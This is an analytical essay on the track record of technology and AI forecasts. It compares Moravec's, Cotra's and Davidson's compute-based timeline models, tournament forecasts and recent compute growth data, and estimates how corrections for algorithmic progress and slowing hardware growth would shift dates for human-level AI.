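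A trend can also be predictable without a roadmap. Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies improve faster than other technologies but follow the same kind of curve, and most of those other industries had no roadmap like the chip makers'. This supports Richard Albright's suggestion that forecasts of computing did well because the trends were already visible.

Software forecasters had much less data than hardware forecasters. The makers of optimisation programs tested their own products, but hardly anyone compared algorithmic progress across fields before Katja Grace's report in 2013. The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in deep learning came in 2020. A forecaster in 1990 had almost no data on algorithmic efficiency to extrapolate from, which probably helps explain why so many old software forecasts predict when milestones will be reached.

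More measurement may not solve the problem. Cotra's forecast was wrong even though she had a measured trend to work from. Recent estimates of software efficiency growth disagree widely, and part of the gain can't be separated from hardware progress. Moore had only five data points in 1965, but everyone could agree on how to count components.

### Milestones with hidden problems

Forecasters often don't know everything that a milestone requires. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that described a "first-step fallacy" in AI, the assumption that a simple program that works is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. The next step is often much harder because the number of possibilities multiplies. If a chess player has 30 legal moves at each turn, a program that looks two moves ahead must consider 900 sequences, and one that looks six moves ahead must consider 729 million.

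Suppose an engineer knows about one unsolved problem and expects it to take ten years, with the same chance of a solution in every year. If there are really k such problems and separate teams work on all of them at once, the average wait for the last solution is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) years

With four problems, the wait is about 21 years, or 40 years if each problem becomes visible only after someone has solved the one before it. The wait is then 2.1 or 4.0 times as long as predicted, much like the ratios for many late milestones, even though the engineer was right about the one problem visible in advance.

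Translation, for example, had a hidden problem that at least one prominent researcher identified before the RAND panel made its forecast. Shannon wrote in 1963 that programs could already translate badly, but that first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of what the text meant. He expected this step to be "rather formidable". A year later, the panel nevertheless forecast grammatical translation for the 1970s.

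Forecasters can also misjudge how much computing power a milestone needs. In 1961 Marvin Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it was possible. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as that machine.

Hardware milestones such as fusion power can also have hidden problems, so this explanation supports the forecast-type view better than the folk claim. It also doesn't explain why some milestones, such as those ChatGPT reached, came earlier than forecast.

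### Late software projects

Many people have worked on late software projects and may therefore expect all software progress to be slow. In 2003, Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen reviewed surveys of how well companies estimate software work. They found that 60% to 80% of projects took more effort or time than planned, and that the average project needed about 30% to 40% more effort.

Physical projects also overrun. *How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, gives average cost overruns for many kinds of project.

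| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| IT | 73% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Roads | 16% |
| Solar power | 1% |

IT projects overrun about as badly as dams, but much less than nuclear plants. A small share of disastrous projects pulls the IT average up, which is probably one reason it is so much higher than Moløkken and Jørgensen's figure. Physical projects differ more from one another than IT differs from the typical physical project. Solar farms consist of many identical panels, while builders of nuclear plants often face a new design or a new site, so repetition may matter more than whether the product is software.

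Project delays are weak evidence about technical progress because an overrun only shows that a project took longer than planned. If a company promises to finish in one year to win a contract and then takes two, the only problem may be that the promise was unrealistic. Most projects also use methods that someone else invented years earlier, so their delays are little guide to how quickly new methods are being developed.

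Measured trends also include past delays. If every new version of a program takes twice as long as its developers planned, a forecaster who extrapolates from actual release dates will still get the right answer. Overruns should mislead people who forecast from plans, such as the executives who promised driverless taxis, but not people who forecast from past results.

### What people remember and count as success

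Old software forecasts may look worse than they were because bold predictions are remembered better than cautious ones. Muehlhauser found no statements about how fast the field would progress in the vast majority of early AI publications. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that computers would soon do much more. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted", and when Marvin Minsky offered some bets about what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see the results. Pierce's doubts are now much less well known than Minsky's predictions.

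Warnings from inside the field are easy to forget too. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the enthusiasm for expert systems, because they worried that expectations were too high. But selective memory can't explain the whole record. The RAND panel's organisers published its full list of forecasts, and the panel was still decades too early on translation.

People may also stop counting a program as intelligent once it works. Some early AI researchers saw chess as the key to intelligence, but few people still did by the time a computer beat the world champion. In 1984 *Fortune* wrote that expert systems had no more claim to intelligence than many ordinary programs, although companies were already using them. If people stop calling successful programs "AI", the field will seem to have failed more often than it did.

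It can be reasonable for people to change their minds about whether a task requires intelligence. Chess programs won mostly by fast searching, so people learned that chess didn't require general intelligence. Shifting definitions also do little harm when the original question was precise, such as whether a machine will score above 150 on an IQ test.

Changing definitions have made hardware forecasts look more accurate. Mollick argues that Moore's law looks like one accurate forecast because people kept revising it as the industry changed. The doubling time for memory chips was about 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and the industry adopted that pace as Moore's law only after it had become established. Moore's 1975 chart also left out the years 1965 to 1968, when no product came close to the most complex chip that manufacturers could have made. Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder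 at Intel, reprinted the chart in popular articles without explaining the omission, so progress looked smoother than it had been.

Money affects forecasts as well. The AI researcher Patrick Winston said in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Forecasters also rarely face penalties for being wrong. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* suggests this is one reason so few of MIT Technology Review's predicted breakthroughs became large businesses.

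But hardware companies have products to sell too. An Intel executive promised 30 GHz processors, and a SanDisk executive promised that flash memory would soon be cheaper than disks. The incentive to exaggerate may be stronger for software if software is easier to demonstrate impressively long before it is reliable, as happened with self-driving cars. That incentive can't explain the RAND panel's optimism about translation, since the panellists answered anonymously and weren't trying to sell a translation program.

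## What the record implies for AI timelines

### Dates based on hardware alone

The simplest AI timelines estimate how much computing a human brain does, then extend the trend in computing prices until a cheap machine can do as much. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina because robot vision programs do similar work. By his estimate, a retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put its capacity at 100 trillion instructions per second.

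Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at about three trillion instructions per second, or one-thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and an estimate ten times higher would have fit just as well if Kasparov used one part in 300.

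Moravec's date also depended on how much he thought anyone would pay. He expected supercomputers to pass the brain's capacity by about 2008, but he thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He therefore based his date on when the price would fall to about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. That was a good hardware forecast. In 2019, $1,000 worth of graphics cards could do about 25 trillion ordinary operations per second, or roughly 150 trillion with the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use.

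Moravec's economic reasoning was much worse. Companies now train AI on machines that cost billions of dollars because they can copy a trained model for every customer. Moravec had described the same method for robots, in which a big computer at the factory would do the learning and cheap robots would receive copies, but he didn't conclude that the big computer would be worth buying early.

Moravec assumed that AI software improves as fast as researchers get better hardware. This matched his experience of robot vision, where a million instructions per second were enough to follow a white line and 100 million were enough to follow a road. In Moravec and Hanson (1998), a published exchange about the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose hardware mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, a laboratory could speed up progress by firing most of its researchers and giving the rest supercomputers.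 Hanson was pointing out a gap in the argument, but the suggestion looks less absurd now that a few companies do the largest training runs.

Ray Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity was 200 times Moravec's, but if price-performance doubles every year, that difference delays affordable brain-level hardware by less than eight years. Kurzweil expected such hardware in 2019 and human-level AI in 2029, with some of the software coming from brain scans. Moravec allowed a longer gap, predicting human-level robots for about 2040. Neither man could calculate this gap from a hardware trend, so both forecasts of human-level machines depended on guesses about software.

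Hardware progress alone reveals little about when AI will match human abilities, as a rough calculation shows. At the rate Moravec estimated, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in 30 years. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten, and it was far less capable than a 30-year-old. Either the brain performs far more operations than Moravec estimated, or models trained with the methods of 2020 learned far less from each operation than people do, and the price of computers can't show which.

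### Cotra's biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model treats software as a separate input. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when a developer could afford it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the FLOP needed with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra used several "biological anchors", including the computation a brain does in a lifetime, the information in the human genome and the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one wide probability distribution.
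2. Reduce the requirement as algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.
3. Estimate how many FLOP a dollar will buy. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years from 2025.
4. Estimate how much a developer will spend on one training run. She assumed $1 billion in 2025 and roughly $100 billion by 2040. After that, growth would slow until spending levelled off at 1% of the largest economy's output.

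Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP required

Because the computation requirement is a distribution, the result is a probability for each year. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Cotra's main inputs gave an 8% chance that a developer could afford enough computation by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that in 2020 she gave transformative AI about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. By 2022 her median had moved to 2040.

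Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than the benchmark studies implied, for the reasons given earlier. She had not read most of Katja Grace's 2013 study and relied on a colleague's summary, which put halving times at 13 to 36 months. She called her adjustment a matter of judgement and expected some readers to prefer a faster rate.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research argued that Cotra's 2020 model gave too little weight to early dates, partly because it used single values for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices, which left out the uncertainty in both. Hobbhahn had listed his disagreements before checking which way they moved the date, which is some protection against choosing only those that favored one conclusion. He also had two more years of data than Cotra.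 Even so, in December 2023 he added a note saying that he now expected AI to arrive sooner than in the most aggressive version of his forecast, with a median of 2030 or earlier.

Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, noticed that such a complicated model could depend on one or two uncertain numbers. He mainly criticized the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the thinly researched figure for algorithms almost in passing. Astral Codex Ten says his general criticism was right, since the figure for algorithms turned out to matter most.

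### Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model

In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extension of Cotra's model in which AI helps speed up its own development. Davidson measured progress by the share of economic tasks that AI could do, weighted by how much people earned from them in 2020. He estimated that effective compute would have to grow 100-fold to take AI from 1% of tasks to 20%, and another 10,000-fold to reach 100%. In his main scenario, full automation needed 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

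The feedback works in two ways. When AI can do a noticeable share of work, investors see how valuable it could be and spend more on chips and research. AI also does some of the research itself. Davidson assumed that each doubling of research input, from people or machines, would produce 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If research input grows 2.4-fold in a year, for example, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.4^1.25, or about three.

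Forecast dates for AI are sensitive to early errors about algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve faster than expected, AI becomes useful for research sooner, and algorithms then improve faster still. But this effect is small for most of the period, because speeding up the automated part of research helps only a little while people still do most of the work. In Davidson's model, the sharp acceleration occurs near full automation.

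Davidson's median date was 2043, and the main scenario in the interactive version of the model reached full automation in about 2040.

### How the inputs compare with the outcomes

Cotra and Davidson both put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when the actual rate was 200%. The effect on total growth is less clear because two sources give different figures. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while it actually grew 10.7-fold. John Crox's report card lists expected growth of 2.5-fold in Davidson's model and actual growth of about 12-fold.

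Both figures include threefold growth in efficiency. They differ because Alexander multiplies it by 3.6 for growth in physical computation, while Crox multiplies it by at least four.

The expected figures are harder to explain. Davidson's settings had physical computation roughly doubling each year and efficiency growing about 1.25-fold, for a total of 2.5. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 give a total of about 2.3, with spending, FLOP per dollar and efficiency each growing about 1.3-fold. She expected faster growth before 2025, because spending had to rise from perhaps $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion, and 3.6 might describe those years. But 3.6 is also Alexander's figure for the actual growth of physical computation, so he may have compared the wrong two numbers.

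The share of the error that came from software depends on which comparison is used. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in Alexander's comparison but a little over half in Crox's. Davidson also underestimated hardware growth, by a factor of about two each year.

Cotra's error on hardware may have gone the other way. In 2022 she updated her price forecast to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025. With her $1 billion budget, that would pay for a training run of 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That makes Cotra's figure nearly eight times too high (E = −0.9), though she was also counting secret training runs, which outsiders can't measure.

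Cotra's two errors partly offset each other, and whether she overestimated or underestimated effective compute in 2025 depends on which measurement of algorithmic progress is right. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, she underestimated the total gain by a factor of 65, and even after the offset, effective compute in 2025 was about nine times higher than she expected. If it grew only 1.57-fold a year, the lowest recent estimate, she underestimated the gain by a factor of 2.6, and effective compute was about three times lower than she expected.

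### Tournament forecasts of the same inputs

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included several questions close to Cotra's inputs. The table compares her figures with the superforecasters' medians, mostly as Hadshar reports them. The later evidence comes from the efficiency studies described earlier, Epoch AI's data on chip prices, and the estimates of company spending in its *Data Insights*.

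| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Above $35 million by mid-2023, but then still far below $1 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | Above both by mid-2023 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years for AI chips, 2023–2025 |
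| Time for spending on a training run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6 to 8 months for total computing spending at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Halving time for algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years, for image recognition | About 9 months for image recognition |

The comparison is inexact because the superforecasters were predicting retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts large companies get. The halving and doubling times also cover decades, so a few fast years can't prove them wrong. But the superforecasters' figures for 2024 were out of date by mid-2023. Their price and budget together imply a training run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and Grok 4 used 20 times as much the following summer.

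The forecasters' written reasons help explain the error. Many took the cost of training runs at the time and multiplied it by a modest factor, arguing that costs had been stable at about $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting budgets. Some started from old chip prices and so forecast future prices higher than the current ones. Cotra had instead asked how much a large company could afford to spend if it believed the result would be valuable. Her forecast for 2025 was too high, but she was right that spending could rise very quickly.

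This is better evidence for the hardware half of the folk claim than most of the old forecasts, since dozens of skilled forecasters underestimated both price-performance and spending. It doesn't support the software half, because the halving time they forecast for algorithms was equivalent to growth of 54% a year, slower than the best estimate for the preceding decade, about 150%.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050, and even their most aggressive inputs give about 2065. The biggest cause of the later dates is the slow growth in spending that they forecast. Hadshar also tried making the superforecasters' forecast for algorithms more cautious, as Cotra had done with hers, and the results hardly changed.

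Yet the superforecasters' predictions about inputs such as chips and algorithms don't fully explain their scepticism. Their figures imply a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The direct question defined transformative AI by its economic effect, as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%. Someone could reasonably expect the computation to be affordable and still doubt that such growth would follow. Correcting the forecasts of chips and algorithms would not remove that doubt.

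### How much computation is enough

Alexander presents the old models as nearly right apart from one bad input, and writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with the correct growth rates. Crox's calculation doesn't quite support this, because he also changed the estimate of how much computation full automation would need.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
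| Faster growth in computation and efficiency | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, with growth slowing from 2025 (Crox's main scenario) | By the end of 2028 |

Crox reduced the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then added most of Davidson's six-order gap to the effective compute those systems had used. Some evidence supports a low percentage, such as tests in which AI did as well as researchers given the same few hours. But Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible, and nobody can reliably measure the percentage. The 2.5% guess alone moved the date further than the corrected growth rates did. The 2030 date Alexander quotes is the mean of Crox's three scenarios. Growth slows in the main scenario, and slows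 more sharply in the conservative one, which reaches full automation in about 2035. The aggressive scenario has no slowdown and reaches full automation by the end of 2026, so it has almost certainly failed.

Cotra's requirement is uncertain too. Alexander argues that her anchors turned out well because the extreme ones roughly cancel, leaving an average close to the most plausible one, a brain-sized system that can handle tasks lasting hours or days. Some readers replied that this was luck, not a reason to trust the method. An absurdly high estimate and an absurdly low one can average out to something sensible even if neither contains any information. In the evolution anchor, for example, nearly all the computation takes place in the nervous systems of nematodes (tiny worms), and it is hard to see what that has to do with training an AI.

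The objection has some mathematics behind it. Suppose a calculation multiplies five numbers, and each is typically wrong by a factor of two in a random direction. The errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of

10^(0.30 × √5) ≈ 4.7

That is good enough for many purposes. But if one of the five could be wrong by a factor of a million, estimating the other four carefully makes almost no difference. People can measure spending, prices and efficiency at least roughly, but they can't measure how much computation human-level AI needs until someone builds it.

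Alexander and his critics also disagree about whether AI has changed in a way Cotra's model couldn't capture. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted that new methods would make her calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened, and treats the reasoning models of 2024 as a moderate improvement. Some of his critics think those models are exactly what Yudkowsky meant. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a large advance but probably used no more than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. A common reply is that reasoning gives one large gain, after which further progress again requires more computation, because long reasoning takes so much of it to run. Either way, a forecaster who tracked only training computation would have missed part of the improvement.

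### What each answer would do to a current timeline

The earlier formula for milestones gives the wait in years as the gap in orders of magnitude divided by log10 of the annual growth factor in effective compute. Suppose the gap is six orders of magnitude and physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, as Cotra assumed, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year and the wait is about 9.0 years. If they improve threefold, as later estimated, effective compute grows 10.8-fold a year and the wait is about 5.8 years. Correcting the rate for algorithms therefore brings the date forward by a little over three years.

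A forecaster in December 2026 who used the later estimate would get a date in late 2032. The table shows how each of the three answers might change that date. It uses slightly faster hardware growth and the lowest recent estimate for algorithms to represent the folk claim, and Anson Ho's guess of tenfold growth in software to represent the reversal view. The gap of six orders of magnitude is only an assumption, as are the limits of three and nine in the last row.

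| Answer | Hardware growth per year | Software growth per year | Gap | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 6 | 5.8 years |
| Folk claim | 4.0-fold | 1.6-fold | 6 | 7.4 years |
| Reversal view | 3.6-fold | 10-fold | 6 | 3.9 years |
| Forecast-type view | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 3 to 9 | 2.9 to 8.7 years |

The folk claim delays the date by less than two years, because its two corrections partly cancel out. The forecast-type view does not change the central date but makes the range much wider, because human-level AI is a milestone and nobody knows what it requires. At 10.8-fold annual growth, each order of magnitude in the gap adds almost exactly one year. Crox's revision of the requirement would by itself move this date by about four years, more than correcting Cotra's rate for algorithms did.

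This is why a blanket correction is unsafe. Suppose a forecaster adds 30% to the 5.8-year wait because software usually arrives late, making it 7.5 years. If the true gap is three orders of magnitude instead of six, the correct wait was 2.9 years, and the correction made the forecast worse. The forecaster can be right that software usually arrives late and still not know whether the gap estimate was too high or too low.

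Old milestones don't provide a usable multiplier either. Good translation took at least 3.5 times as long as the RAND panel expected, which would stretch a 5.8-year wait to 20 years or more. AI solved a long-standing mathematics problem in a tenth of the time researchers expected, which would shorten the same wait to seven months. A forecaster could defend either milestone as the better comparison.

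Forecasters also risk correcting the same error twice. Cotra estimated how much computing power would be needed with 2020 algorithms, so each year that algorithms have improved faster than she assumed moves her forecast date earlier. A forecaster who starts from what AI can do today has already counted that progress. Shortening that forecaster's timeline because Cotra underestimated algorithms makes sense only if the forecaster still assumes a rate of algorithmic progress like hers.

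Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat the agreement between methods as a stronger signal. Moravec and I. J. Good, by contrast, moved their dates for human-level or general-purpose machines later as they learned more. The repeated movement towards earlier dates suggests that forecasters had been too pessimistic by their own later standards. But Sarma and colleagues stress that nobody can calibrate forecasts of human-level AI, because none has come true, and that no independent group has validated the most influential models. Survey respondents and market traders also read the same news, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

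### Future growth rates

All these calculations assume that recent growth will continue, but there is some reason to doubt that for hardware. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown weren't statistically significant, and they may reflect a pause between products, since Nvidia hadn't yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

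Growth of 2.5-fold a year is still very fast, but slower than that of the largest training runs, which Epoch AI puts at about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers can sustain the faster growth for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips. If training runs grow 3.6-fold a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, that share has to rise by 44% a year. A developer that started with a tenth of all chips would need every chip in the world after a little over six years, and would have to compete with other developers for chips long before that.

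The leading companies have room to expand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to other users. But it also notes that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production would take dramatic changes in the economy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost about $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power.

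Other measures haven't slowed as much. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The capacity to run AI agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Being able to run more agents at once matters if AI does much of the research, but it doesn't directly make larger training runs possible.

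Both the size and timing of a slowdown affect the wait. If physical computation grows only 2.5-fold a year from now on, the 5.8-year wait becomes 6.9 years. If it grows 3.6-fold a year for two more years and then 1.5-fold, the wait is about 8.0 years. If the slower hardware growth also limits experiments, so that efficiency grows only twofold a year after the first two years, the wait is about 10.2 years. A forecaster who treats hardware and software as independent would miss this last effect, which could easily be larger than any correction for bias.

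AI could push in the other direction by speeding up research on algorithms. Google has made two statements about this that seem to conflict. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says that AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

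Both statements could be true. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and that help could matter without making the whole process much faster. If AI writes code in half the time but researchers still wait weeks for a training run to finish, progress speeds up only slightly. The October report is better evidence for a timeline because it addresses the overall pace of research, while the head of a company has commercial reasons to make its progress sound exciting. But a company also has reasons to leave a dangerous acceleration out of its own safety documents.

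Heavy use of AI doesn't prove that research is moving faster either. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month, but no research output has grown nearly that fast.

The lack of a measured acceleration at Google is only weak evidence against Davidson's model, because the model produces little acceleration while people still do most of the research. In Crox's main scenario, AI can do more than 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, yet the pace of progress has barely changed. A model in which AI never speeds up research would look the same at this stage, so the observation can't be used to tell them apart. If AI raised efficiency growth from threefold to fivefold a year, the 5.8-year wait would fall to 4.8 years. But the measured growth rate already includes any help AI has given so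 far, so adding a bonus for that help would count it twice.
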